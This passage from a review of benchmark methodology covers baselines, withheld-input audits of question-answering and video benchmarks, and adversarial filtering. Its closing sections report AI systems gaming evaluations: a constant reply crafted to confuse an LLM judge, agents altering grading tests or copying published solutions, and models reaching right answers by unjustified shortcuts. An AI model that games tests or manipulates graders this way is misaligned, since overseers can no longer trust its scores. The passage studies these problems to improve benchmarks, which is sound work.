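The choice of data also affects how well a simple baseline does. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* (Sun, Zhu and Chen, 2026) studied the simpler task of predicting whether a gene's expression changes and in which direction. Always giving a gene's most common answer was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but this rule failed on the full, unfiltered data. On that data, a nearest-neighbour program matched methods based on large language models.

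### When the positive control is too good

The duplicate relies on two random halves of the cells being independent measurements, but *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (Xuanrui Huang, 2026) shows that they may not be. In these experiments, a virus carries the CRISPR guide into a limited number of cells, which then multiply. The descendants of one cell form a clone and share its peculiarities. Both random halves usually contain cells from the same clones, so they can agree even if the perturbation has no effect.

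To test this, Xuanrui Huang used guides aimed at genes that are inactive in T cells, a type of immune cell. These guides should have no effect, so the apparent effects in two independent halves of the cells should point the same way about 50% of the time. Random halves agreed for 96% to 100% of the targets. When each half contained cells with a different guide for the same gene, and so no shared clones, they agreed for 48% to 55%. The two guides might have had different side effects, so Huang also split cells with the same guide by an inherited marker that differs between clones, which removed most of the excess agreement. Measuring more cells would reduce random noise but leave the same clones in both halves, so it would not solve the problem.

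In a screen like this one, a duplicate sets too high a ceiling and can make a metric seem better calibrated than it is. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used data from cell lines, where the effect was much smaller, so it probably does little to weaken the case against their metrics. The same effect can also inflate a network's own score. Some published networks predict a perturbation's effect in one cell state, such as resting T cells, from its effect in another. When both sets of cells came from the same clones, these networks scored well even on perturbations that should have no effect. For one of them, STATE, the advantage disappeared when the test cells came from different clones.

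### Where the sides still differ

Both sides now accept that correlation computed on changes from control cells can favour the mean baseline, but they still disagree about how to weight errors. Weighted metrics suit someone choosing 20 genes for a follow-up experiment, who mainly needs the strongest changes to be right. Checking a drug target for side effects also requires knowing which genes will stay the same, so a metric that nearly ignores falsely predicted changes would be a poor choice.

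Their conclusions also concern different baselines. Miller and colleagues show that deep networks can beat baselines that contain little or no information about the perturbation, such as the mean. These are easier to beat than the random forest, or a linear model that uses experiments on another cell line, so a network can beat them and still be a worse choice than a simpler program. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, concludes that "the jury is still out" and that metrics should depend on the intended use. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze suggest predicting outcomes that matter more directly, such as how fast cells multiply.

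### Baselines built by a language model

Good baselines take time to build, so Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could build them. They collected 36 prediction tasks from papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper had introduced or tested a deep learning method, for example to predict how well a substance dissolves or where a protein is found in a cell.

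For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and the test inputs, but not the test answers. It wrote a program that had to run within 30 minutes, without specialised graphics chips or networks trained on other data. The researchers made five separate attempts per task and used the median score. They compared it with the score of a trivial predictor and the published score of the deep learning method:

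simple baseline strength = (baseline score − trivial score) ÷ (published score − trivial score)

A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means it matches the published method. In the solubility task, the trivial predictor had an error of 1.10 and the published method 0.95. A baseline with an error of 0.98 would have a strength of (0.98 − 1.10) ÷ (0.95 − 1.10) = 0.8. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because both differences are negative.

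The median strength over the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The automatic baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks, and its strength was below 50% on six. All six used raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic positions instead of ready-made tables, but the baseline did well on some other tasks with these kinds of input.

A baseline with a strength of 95% can still be much less accurate than the published method. In a task on the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor had an error of 11.2 and the published method 0.254. A baseline with an error of 0.80 would have a strength of 95%, but its error would be more than three times that of the published method. A high percentage is easier to reach when the trivial predictor is weak, so the 12 tasks on which the baseline matched the published method are better evidence than the median strength.

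Some of these baselines are also not very simple. The instructions asked for a reasonable program, not necessarily a simple one, and allowed neural networks. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a software library mainly used for neural networks, and 85 used boosted decision trees. A match shows that a program written quickly and run on modest hardware can do as well as the published method, but not always that a neural network was unnecessary.

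Another 23 attempts produced no score, and counting them as zero lowers the mean strength to 79.6%. The researchers also compared the baselines with published scores rather than rerunning the deep learning methods, and sometimes used only one of the several data splits in the original paper. The task instructions often stated the score to beat.

Claude may also have seen some of the papers or datasets during training. An experiment on nine tasks, four of them from the main set, gives some evidence of how much this affected the scores. The median strength was 0.88 with the full paper and all the training data, 0.82 without the paper, 0.62 with the abstract and a tenth of the training data, and 0.17 with the abstract but no training data. At least on these tasks, the baselines therefore depended mainly on the data provided, and remembered answers can explain only a small part of their scores.

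These baselines are most useful for checking whether a new method improves on what an ordinary program can do. They can't show whether the benchmark measures the intended skill, because a flaw such as near-duplicates in the test set can raise the scores of both the published method and the automatic baseline.

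## 2024–2026: auditing question-answering benchmarks by withholding input

Before 2019, researchers found shortcuts in VQA and SNLI by withholding the photograph or the premise. Large language models have made such tests urgent again. The early blind baselines were small networks that relied almost entirely on what they learned from the benchmark's training set. A large language model can also use general knowledge to answer questions from a benchmark it was not trained for, and it can detect subtle differences in wording between right and wrong answers. Its training data may also include the test itself.

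### Answers without a question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models the answer options from multiple-choice text benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models did significantly better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. They needed only a few examples in the prompt, whereas the hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 needed a large training set. Larger models tended to score higher.

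A model could answer correctly from the options alone in several ways. Right answers may differ in style from wrong ones, for example if the right answers come from a textbook and someone quickly made up the others. The model may have memorized the item. It may also infer the question from the options, which is the "abduction" in the title of the paper by Balepur and colleagues. If the options are Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Nice, the question is probably about the capital of France. Balepur and colleagues therefore treat the options-only score as an upper limit on what stylistic cues contribute in this setting. They recommend reporting it beside the usual baseline and writing right and wrong answers in the same way.

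### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that ordinary blind tests of image and video benchmarks miss a kind of shortcut. They distinguish two kinds:

- Knowledge-based shortcuts come from what a model learned before the test. "How tall is the refrigerator?" has a fairly safe answer for anyone who knows the usual size of refrigerators.
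- Statistical shortcuts come from patterns in the benchmark's own questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of rooms, "2" is the answer to over half of the counting questions. In CV-Bench, a test on images, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them.

An ordinary blind test mainly measures the first kind, because a model that has not trained on the benchmark has not learned that "2" is a good guess. Developers can train a model on these patterns without using the test set. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement may have come from learning the patterns.

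The Test-set Stress-Test measures how much of a benchmark such patterns give away. It uses cross-validation, a standard way to test a program on data it has not trained on:

1. Divide the test set at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and right answers of four folds.
3. Score it on the fifth fold, without images. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the right option. For a numerical question, it depends on how close the answer is.
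4. Repeat until each fold has been the held-out one.

Every question then has a bias score from a model that did not train on it. A high score means that the question is probably answerable without the image. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all questions. Subtracting the same model's score before training removes the part due to prior knowledge and leaves the part due to training on the test set. For example, if the model gives the right answer to a counting question a probability of 0.3 before training and 0.7 afterwards, the bias score is 0.7, and patterns in the other questions account for 0.4 of it.

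| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. The largest gains are on the two benchmarks that generate questions from templates. MMStar is a control, since its designers chose questions that need the image. An ordinary blind test would not distinguish MMStar from VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, on which the untrained model scored 25.5. But training added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar.

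MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge in many subjects, shows the reverse. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, yet Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the other folds. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from earlier knowledge. That is plausible, but the MMMU set has only 847 multiple-choice questions, so Qwen2-7B also had much less to learn from. "Earlier knowledge" could include memorised MMMU questions as well as facts about the subject, and the test does not separate them.

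A second version of the test replaces the language model with a random forest that uses hand-made features, such as the average size of the named object in the training folds. This version is less general, but it shows designers which pattern to fix. On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, the random forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a simple frequency baseline, and relied almost entirely on the typical size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90 centimetres and hardly vary, so a program can estimate their size without looking at them. Typical size is a poor predictor for ceiling lights, which average 72 centimetres with a standard deviation of 56.

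If such a feature depends on the held-out question's own answer, the program will appear to have found a shortcut that no real system could use. To detect this leak, Brown and colleagues suggest scrambling the answers in the held-out fold and confirming that none of its features change. Random folds can also exaggerate the result by putting questions about the same room in both training and testing. When the researchers kept each room in a single fold, the random forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0.

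### Removing the questions with the highest bias scores

Brown and colleagues propose a repair called Iterative Bias Pruning, which repeatedly removes a batch of questions with the highest bias scores and recalculates the scores for the rest. It stops when it has removed a set number of questions or no remaining score is above a chosen threshold. Recalculating matters because deleting items can create new shortcuts, as in natural language inference.

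To judge a repaired benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between a model's scores with and without the video, and compared it with the gap after removing the same number of questions at random. For the model trained on the 10,000 template questions, the gap on the full VSI-Bench was 12.4 points. Removing 54% of the questions at random left it at about 12.4. Iterative pruning within each question type widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7, and the researchers' handwritten filters widened it to 16.7.

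The hand-filtered version was released as VSI-Bench-Debiased. On it, the model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. The gap changed much less for five other models that had used the patterns less, by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. The exception was Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, whose gap widened by 6.8 points.

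The choice of questions to remove is also rather unstable. The language model version selected 200 questions and the random forest version selected 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. Replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. As a negative control, the researchers pruned MMMU, where they expected no benefit, and the gap stayed within the range produced by random removal.

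### Five levels of attack

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, applied a wider range of tests to 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. They use the term "attacker" for a system that tries to answer with restricted information. Their "attack pyramid" arranges attackers in five levels, each with more information than the one before. The last column counts the benchmarks that failed at each level after passing all earlier ones.

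| Level | New information | Attackers | Benchmarks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | Answer options | A rule that picks the most common answer position; Claude Opus 5 | 17 |
| Text | The question | Gemini 3.5 Flash; Claude Opus 5 | 13 |
| Pool | Other test items and their answers | Programs that copy from, retrieve or learn from those items | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 frames | Gemini 3.5 Flash; Claude Opus 5 | 27 |
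| Order | Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | Gemini 3.5 Flash; Qwen3-VL-8B | 15 |
| Unbroken | – | – | 38 |

The exploitability of a benchmark is the best margin over chance that any attacker achieves:

exploitability = accuracy of the strongest attacker − chance

The researchers compare this with a reference accuracy, which is normally the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 32 frames in the right order. A benchmark breaks at the first level where

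exploitability ≥ reference accuracy − chance − 5 points

Chance accuracy appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a benchmark counts as broken when an attacker scores within 5 points of the reference. Five points is roughly the margin of error for accuracy on 300 questions, the usual sample from each benchmark.

ExAct asks models to choose the right expert comment on a video of a person performing a physical skill. Each item has five options, so chance is 20%. Claude Opus 5 received only the options and chose correctly on 240 of 300 items, or 80%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69% with the video. The exploitability is 80 − 20 = 60 points, above the 69 − 20 − 5 = 44 needed, so ExAct breaks at the first level. A model that scored 85% on ExAct would be only 5 points above Claude Opus 5's score from the options alone.

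One of its items shows how this is possible. Four of the five comments on a basketball shot begin "The player should" and give a reason for the advice, while the correct one begins "The participant should" and gives none. Balepur and colleagues warned about this kind of stylistic difference.

Other benchmarks reveal answers through their options or through repeated questions. One MMR-V item requires choosing a suitable title for a video from ten vague titles and "Black Mirror - Social Credit System". Both text-level attackers correctly chose the specific one. TimeScope repeats a question about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee, with the same options and answer, for an hour-long video and a three-minute one. A program that gets the first item right can therefore copy its answer to the second.

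The frame level is harder to interpret because it combines two different attacks. A single frame came within 5 points of the reference on only 8 of 78 benchmarks, while captions did so on 23. A vision model wrote the captions from 32 frames, and they describe those moments in order. A benchmark on which captions come close to the reference may therefore still require information from the whole video. The result shows that short descriptions can carry that information, which weakens the claim that a benchmark tests fine visual detail more than the claim that it tests following events.

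### Shuffled frames

If a question depends on the order of events, shuffling the video's frames should make it much harder. Song and colleagues shuffled the frames in 51 of the benchmarks that had passed the first four levels. Models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy with shuffled frames, and 78% with frames from only a tenth of the video.

These percentages include accuracy from guessing, so the share of its advantage over chance that a model keeps is more informative. The same was true when researchers deleted nouns from inference items. If a model scores 60% where chance is 25%, keeping 78% of its score means keeping 62% of its advantage over chance, while keeping 96% means keeping 93%.

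Shuffling a video's frames is a fair test only for benchmarks meant to measure understanding of order. It doesn't change the layout of a room, for example. Of 15 benchmarks whose papers claim to test reasoning about time, six still had over 90% of their original accuracy after shuffling. But eight of the 15 had already failed at an earlier level of the audit, and accuracy fell by at least a quarter on six of the other seven. On TVBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 63% to about 30%, slightly below chance. Even when accuracy stays high, a model may have worked out the order from the content, since a glass that is half full in one frame and full in another was probably being filled.

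### Repeated questions and effective size

A benchmark with thousands of items may contain far fewer distinct questions. Song and colleagues found that near-duplicate questions make up at least half the items in 63 benchmarks. Usually, the same question is asked about many videos. Only about 1% of the sample were copies of whole items, with the same video, options and answer.

To measure variety, the researchers calculate the similarity of every pair of items by multiplying the similarity of their videos by that of their questions. They put the results in an n × n table, divide it by n, and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n, which add up to 1 and behave like the shares of separate groups. The effective size is

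effective size = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λ_n ln λ_n))

If 200 items consist of four groups of 50 identical items, and the groups have nothing in common, four of the eigenvalues are 0.25, the rest are 0, and the effective size is 4. If all 200 items are completely different, the effective size is 200. In the real benchmarks, 200 items had a median effective size of 32, and in 39 benchmarks the effective size was 20 or less.

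A small effective size means a narrow test, but not necessarily a bad one. ExAct's effective size is only 4, partly because every item has the same question and the measure ignores the answer options, which vary. A small effective size also doesn't make the scores erratic. Across 110 benchmarks, effective size had almost no correlation (0.04) with how consistently two halves of a benchmark scored the same systems.

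Overlap between benchmarks is a separate problem. The samples from PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI share 191 questions, and models score almost the same on both, so good results on both provide little more evidence than good results on one.

### Why newer benchmarks broke earlier

Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 broke before the attackers received any image, made up of 5 of the 26 released by the end of 2024 (19%) and 30 of the 89 released in 2025 and 2026 (34%). Song and colleagues suggest that language models are the cause, because designers now often use them to write or polish questions and answers. This can make the answer guessable from the text and leave recurring patterns in the options.

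The overall difference could be due to chance, since there are so few older benchmarks that a standard significance test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.2. The evidence for a difference is stronger at the text and pool levels, where newer benchmarks account for 17 of the 18 failures. That fits the suggested cause, but other things changed after 2024, including the subjects that benchmarks cover.

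### What a broken benchmark proves

Answering without the video is sometimes legitimate. For example, a model that knows chemistry should not need to watch an experiment to answer questions meant to test that knowledge. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only the attacks that matched each benchmark's purpose. They ignored the text-level attackers for 32 benchmarks on reasoning and knowledge, and the order-level attackers for all but the 18 benchmarks that test understanding of time. The number of unbroken benchmarks rose from 38 to 53, and the number that broke without any image fell from 35 to 29. Newer benchmarks still failed more often at these levels (28%, compared with 15% for older ones).

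Memorised test items could also explain a high blind score. The researchers looked for signs that the questions had been in training data, using three open language models and a search of a large public collection of training text. Blind scores were higher on benchmarks whose text was more predictable to one of these models, with a correlation of 0.38. That is weak evidence of memorisation, because predictable questions are also easier to guess. Exact matches are no better as evidence, since blind models scored below chance on MORSE-500, where all the sampled questions appear in the collection, and 96% on VAU-Bench, where none do.

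The attacking models are also much newer than many of the benchmarks. Designers in 2023 could not have tested their questions against Claude Opus 5, so a benchmark that fails the audit now may have been sound when it was released. But for someone reading a new model's score, whether the benchmark is sound now matters more. Stronger attacking models cannot explain why newer benchmarks do worse than older ones, since both faced the same models.

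Comparing the attacker with the reference is more of a problem because they can be different models. In the ExAct example, the attacker was Claude Opus 5 and the reference was Gemini 3.5 Flash, so part of the difference may reflect the models instead of the benchmark. When the researchers used Claude Opus 5 as the reference throughout, the number of unbroken benchmarks rose from 38 to 48, and the number that broke without an image fell from 35 to 31. The tolerance mattered more. Lowering it from 5 points to 3 left 45 benchmarks unbroken, and raising it to 8 left only 19.

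A benchmark can also count as broken because it is too hard for the reference model, rather than because it has a shortcut. LongTimeScope, which uses very long videos, counts as broken on its answer options alone. Chance is 17%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 19% even with 128 frames. A baseline therefore needs to beat chance by only 19 − 17 − 5 = −3 points to break the benchmark, which random guessing does. Yet Claude Opus 5 improved from 28% with 32 frames to 45% with 600, so the video clearly helps.

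A benchmark that withstands these tests may still contain shortcuts that the researchers did not try to exploit. Song and colleagues describe their exploitability figures as lower bounds, and Brown and colleagues describe their gains the same way. Neither test can rule out a cue that appears only when a model combines the text with the full video, for the same reason that a failed hypothesis-only baseline cannot show that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

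### Adversarial filtering

Both teams used their results to build harder tests by removing the items that attackers could answer, a form of adversarial filtering. Brown and colleagues recount that the text benchmarks SWAG and HellaSwag used an early form that replaced wrong answers a program could easily reject. A later method, AFLite, repeatedly removes the items that simple classifiers predict most reliably. Iterative Bias Pruning works the same way, but its classifier receives only the non-visual part of each item.

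Song and colleagues started from about 505,000 question-answer pairs. They removed questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the text, the options or one frame, then those that a smaller model could answer from 32 frames, shuffled or in order. This last step also discards questions that a weak model answers by using the video properly, so it selects for difficulty as well as resistance to shortcuts. Together, the filters removed 76% of the distinct questions. The final benchmark, Video-Index, contains 840 of the hardest questions.

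The main objection to filtering is that it concentrates errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have the wrong answer recorded, and an attacker correctly answers 80% of the other 980. The filter removes 784 good items and keeps 196. It also keeps all 20 faulty items, because an attacker that finds the true answer to one of them is marked wrong. The share of faulty items rises from 2% to 20 ÷ 216, or 9%. If a second attacker solves three-quarters of the remaining good items, the share rises to 20 ÷ 69, or 29%.

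Filtering also favours odd items, because it removes those whose obvious answer is right. In one Video-Index item, a film of a butterfly emerging runs backwards, and the model must say what is happening. All nine open models tested chose the normal direction. The item is a good check of whether a model uses the video, but few real videos run backwards. Without the video, the nine models scored between 1.4% and 7.5% on the benchmark, far below the chance level on most of its sources, because the clues in the text pointed to the wrong answer.

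Song and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to check the recorded answers against the frames for the 3,000 hardest candidates, in an attempt to remove faulty items. This should help, though it may also have favoured questions that Claude can answer. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% when given a fixed set of frames, compared with 19.0% for the best open model. GPT-6 Astra, which was not used in the filtering, provides better evidence about the labels. When it inspected the videos with software tools, its answers matched the recorded ones on 79.3% of the items. A capable model would seldom pick the same wrong answer as a faulty label, so most of the labels are probably right. Human volunteers scored only 55.0%, but this need not mean the labels are bad, because some of the questions are very demanding, such as one about how many price tags a shopper touched during part of a five-minute video.

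Filtering can also make a benchmark unfair to the model used to do it, as SpuriVerse was to GPT-4o. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was used to filter Video-Index, scored 9.5% on it with the video, almost the lowest of the nine open models. The researchers left Qwen3-VL-8B out when they checked how well the benchmark ranks models.

A filtered benchmark can show which of two systems does better on hard items, but its scores do not estimate how often a system answers ordinary questions correctly. Filtering may also change the mix of tasks. VSI-Bench-Debiased omits 86% of the original's medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, and Brown and colleagues advise against using it as a replacement for the original. They add that designers can often repair a question instead of deleting it. For object-size questions, they suggest choosing objects whose sizes vary within each category,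 so that a model has to look at the one in the video.

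## 2024–2026: scores earned by an unintended route

A benchmark can pass every withheld-input audit and still produce misleading scores, because those audits only test whether a system can answer without the picture or the text. They don't show how a system with the full input reaches its answer. This matters more now that many benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to complete a task in many steps. An agent asked to repair a program may work out the repair, find a published one online, or change the tests that check its work. Other benchmarks use a second language model to grade the answers, and a reply can score well by confusing the grader.

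### A reply that ignores the question

AlpacaEval 2.0 tests chatbots on 805 requests. For each request, a version of GPT-4 compares the chatbot's reply with a reference reply and picks the better one. The main score is the chatbot's win rate, adjusted for reply length because language models used as judges tend to prefer long replies.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested programs that give the same reply to every request. Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. A reply written to confuse the judge about which text it was grading won 76.8%, and a version refined by automatic search won 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot at the time. Constant replies of this kind also scored slightly above the best verified systems on two similar benchmarks.

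The researchers refined the constant reply on a public collection of requests instead of the benchmark's own, so keeping the test requests secret would not have prevented this. Because the reply was short, the length adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Two defences also failed. The first was to keep the judge's exact instructions secret and publish only reworded versions. In a test with a smaller judge, a reply refined on reworded instructions still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real ones. The second, a filter for statistically unusual text, did not catch the handwritten reply. Zheng and colleagues suggest building detectors for this kind of manipulation.

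A chatbot would write such a reply only if someone deliberately built it to cheat, so the result does not show that other systems on the leaderboard lacked skill. Anyone who read a few of the replies would notice the cheating, but a win rate is weak evidence if nobody reads the replies and developers gain from a high rank.

### An agent that does nothing

In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop and can look up and change records. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. To pass such a task, it only has to leave the records unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that does nothing passes every impossible task. These make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based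 on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than an agent that does nothing.

The agent that does nothing is a trivial predictor, like the program that calls every chest scan healthy. Designers could detect it by scoring possible and impossible requests separately. Suppose 38 of 100 requests are impossible. The idle agent handles all 38 correctly and none of the other 62. A working agent might correctly handle 20 of the impossible requests and 15 of the possible ones. Its total of 35 is lower, even though it is the only agent that completed any requests. Designers could also pair each impossible request with a similar possible one and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, similar to the strict scoring of picture pairs in balanced VQA.

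Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill in question. Outcome validity means that the automatic check passes if and only if the agent has completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could alter the tests used to grade its work and score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random tests varied the input's values but not its shape. Flaws can also lower scores. In OSWorld, some websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which lowered one agent's score on the web-browsing tasks by 28 points.

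The researchers turned these lessons into a checklist for benchmark designers, who should keep agents away from the answers, clear leftover data between tasks, confirm that a known solution passes, and check for changes the agent should not have made. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

### Right answers by the wrong method

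Most benchmarks check only the final answer, so a science problem with a sound grading rule can still reward the wrong method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) study "solution hacking", in which a model gets the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces the skill being tested with a shortcut that does not establish the answer. Typical shortcuts are numerical search, trying candidates one by one, extending a pattern from a few cases, and guessing a formula or an answer.

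Specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions to hard problems by three language models. Each solution had one judge, who did not know the result of an automatic check for shortcuts. The specialists marked 45.9% of the mathematics solutions as shortcuts, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics. These rates are not typical, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that the automatic check had flagged.

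A panel of three language models judged 3,528 solutions from 11 models to estimate typical rates. The table shows six of the 11 models. Its last column counts only correct answers that the panel did not flag.

| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged as shortcuts | Right answers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
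| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first by ordinary accuracy and third once the flagged answers are removed. With only about 320 solutions per model, the differences among the top three could be due to chance. Gemini's low rate of flagged answers may also be partly an artefact of the judging. Gemini was on the panel, and no model judged its own solutions, so both remaining judges had to agree to flag one of Gemini's, while two votes out of three were enough for models outside the panel.

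Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, but on the hardest problems they appeared in 41.3% of solutions in mathematics, 39.4% in chemistry and 26.9% in physics. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition of a shortcut covers only solutions with right ones. About two-thirds of the shortcuts in physics were guessed formulas, and 60% of those in chemistry were guessed answers.

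Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that specialists had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. With those error rates, however, the panel would overestimate any true rate below about 30%. If a model used shortcuts in 10% of its solutions, for example, the panel would flag 0.61 × 10% + 0.17 × 90%, or about 21%. The panel flagged so few easy problems that false alarms must be rarer on those, so the low rates in the table could be too high or too low. A separate correction based on the specialists' labels did raise the estimates for three strong models in all three subjects.

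The researchers also told three models to derive their answers properly or admit that they couldn't. The strictest version of this instruction cut accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, which they interpret as evidence that much of the score depended on shortcuts. But correct answers that the panel did not flag also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so about 40% of the lost accuracy came from apparently sound solutions. A milder version cut shortcuts from 22.3% to 12.6% of solutions without reducing correct, unflagged answers.

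### When a shortcut is a legitimate skill

Ren and colleagues accept trying candidate answers if this is a standard method for the problem and the check is conclusive. They object when a model recalls a likely answer and never rules out the alternatives. For example, one model had to identify a thallium salt from the percentage of its mass that is thallium. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that this salt is 81% thallium, and stopped without calculating the percentage for any other salt.

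Their main mathematical example is less convincing. The task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found the primes. The researchers count this as a hack because the search replaced a number-theoretic derivation. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so multiplying the six primes together proves that the answer is right. The solution is therefore good evidence that the model can solve such problems, though not that it can produce the intended derivation.

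Whether a route to a score is legitimate depends on what the benchmark is claimed to measure. On questions meant to test knowledge, an early version of the automatic check flagged 75.5% of solutions, although those questions required recalling the answer. For agents, NIST, the US standards institute, compares the test with the real setting it is supposed to imitate. Finding an old repair online is a useful skill for a working programmer. But if the benchmark is meant to show how an agent handles new faults, copying a published repair does not show that, because a new fault has no published repair.

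### Protocol validity

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning from the test data to everything between the task and the score, which it calls the protocol. The protocol includes what the agent can see and change, what feedback it receives and how its work is graded. It is valid if an agent needs the intended skill to succeed. People who read a score as evidence of skill assume the protocol is valid, usually without saying so.

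To show that a shortcut has distorted a score, the researchers look for three things:

- Exposure: the protocol makes available some information or control that could raise the score without the skill, such as a published answer.
- Use: the agent takes advantage of it.
- Misleading score: the agent receives credit for a skill it did not show.

Exposed answers don't distort a score unless the agent uses them. In one task from AutoLab, a set of research and engineering problems, the agent could have read the expected results but wrote a genuine program instead. A score can also mislead when the agent makes no attempt to cheat. In WildClawBench, an agent that was supposed to summarise a book chapter read it and stopped, and its empty submission got full marks.

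The researchers audited 2,385 traces (records of agents' runs) from 15 benchmarks. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, judged each suspicious event and had to cite evidence from the trace. A further check confirmed that the cited evidence existed.

On Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the audit found a problem in 331 of 494 successful runs (67.0%), mostly because agents had found the source paper and copied its solution. For AutoLab the count was 24 of 36, but it includes exposures that no agent used, so it isn't a cheating rate. No other group of traces exceeded 21.7%, and the audit found no problems in five groups. The researchers had preselected suspicious traces from some of the benchmarks, so the rates for those benchmarks don't show how common the problem is on the full benchmarks.

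### How far to trust the model that judges

On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science traces, the judge flagged 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine ones. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 29 ÷ 31, or 0.94. Its recall, the share of copied solutions it flagged, was 29 ÷ 38, or 0.76.

As with the panel that judged science solutions, false alarms matter more when shortcuts are rare. At the same error rates, most of this judge's flags would be wrong if only 5% of runs were copied. It must make fewer false alarms on other benchmarks, because it flagged none of the 820 traces in the five groups without problems. It also agreed with all 21 human labels on another benchmark. Still, researchers would need human labels from each benchmark to know how far to trust the rate it reports there.

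The Frontier Science runs came from GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 was also the default judge, so it may have judged its own runs, which Ren and colleagues took care to prevent. The audit found similar rates for both models, 65.0% and 69.7%, so there is no clear sign that GPT-5.5 favoured its own runs.

### How much a shortcut adds

Shao and colleagues measure the damage as a gap between two scores on the same task:

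gap = score with the shortcut − score without it

They had suitable scores for only five cases. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Case | Origin of the comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for an empty summary | Audited run, scored again after checking the submission | 1.00 |
| Flaw in the scoring of an EdgeBench task | Reported by EdgeBench's developers | 0.859 |
| Answers inferred from feedback in EdgeBench | Reported by EdgeBench's developers | 0.835 |
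| Predictable data in a task about cause and effect | Test built by the researchers | 0.621 |
| Copied solutions in Frontier Science | Traces that closely match the source paper and those that do not | 0.447 |

The gaps are large, but five cases are not enough to establish how large a typical gap is. Only two of the cases come from the audited traces, and the empty summary has the largest gap possible. How much such gaps inflate a benchmark's average also depends on how often they occur. If 5% of runs gain 0.8 each, the average rises by only 0.04.

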